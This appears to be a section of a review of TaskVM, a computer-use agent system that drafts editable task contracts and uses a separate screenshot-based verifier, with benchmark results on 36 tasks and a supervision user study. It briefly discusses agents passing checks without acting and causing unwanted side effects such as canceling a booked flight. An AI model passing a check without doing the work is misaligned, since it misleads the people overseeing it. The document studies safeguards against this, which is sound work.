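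### Stating what must stay the same

Suppose a user wants to postpone a meeting by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight that the user has already booked must not. A check on the calendar and the announcement would pass even if the agent had canceled the flight. TaskVM therefore keeps three kinds of information about a task: the values the user wants, the facts to preserve and what the applications currently show. A result is valid only if:

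```
the observed state has every desired value
and the observed state keeps every preserved fact
```

A model drafts this contract from the goal and the screen, and the user can edit the desired values and mark facts to preserve. A verifier then examines new screenshots without access to the executor's reasoning. It requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so a value that was already right at the start isn't enough. This prevents an agent from passing without acting, which is the flaw the do-nothing test is meant to expose. But the verifier could wrongly reject a run if the meeting was already on the right day and the agent correctly left it alone.

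TaskVM and StateAct take opposite approaches to evidence. TaskVM's models may use only what a person could see on the screen, because hidden identifiers can change and would give the agent access that users don't have. But a screen may not show what actually happened. Yang and colleagues give the example of a booking page that displays a new date even though the airline may not have processed the refund.

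TaskVM was tested on 36 tasks against two simpler agents, and all three used GPT-5.6-sol. A separate program with access to the applications' hidden data decided which tasks had succeeded.

| System | Tasks fully right | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 5.5 hours |
| Agent that acts directly | 18 of 36 | 2.5 hours |
| Agent that plans first | 17 of 36 | 1.9 hours |

TaskVM succeeded on six tasks that the direct agent failed, and failed three that the direct agent completed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. However, the other agents' failures are consistent with TaskVM's design helping. The direct agent often stopped before a website had saved the agent's changes, and the agent that planned first sometimes altered neighboring fields. One of TaskVM's six extra successes required undoing earlier work, which the other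 agents had no command for.

This comparison also measures the whole system. Yang and colleagues did not test TaskVM without its verifier, and they don't report how many of the 15 failed tasks the verifier had approved. They acknowledge that one model filling separate roles can make the same mistakes in each. No users took part in this test either, so it provides little evidence about contracts that people have edited.

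A separate study had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs, once with TaskVM and once through a chat window. On seven-point scales, they rated their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat, and their sense of control at 5.56 and 4.63. But their interventions led to the right result equally often, in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. They answered more questions about the task's state correctly with TaskVM (85% against 73%), though only eight people answered such questions with both interfaces. The recordings allowed only certain responses to each intervention, so results could differ in live use. For now, the evidence that an editable contract increases people's trust in an agent is stronger than the evidence that it helps them correct the agent.
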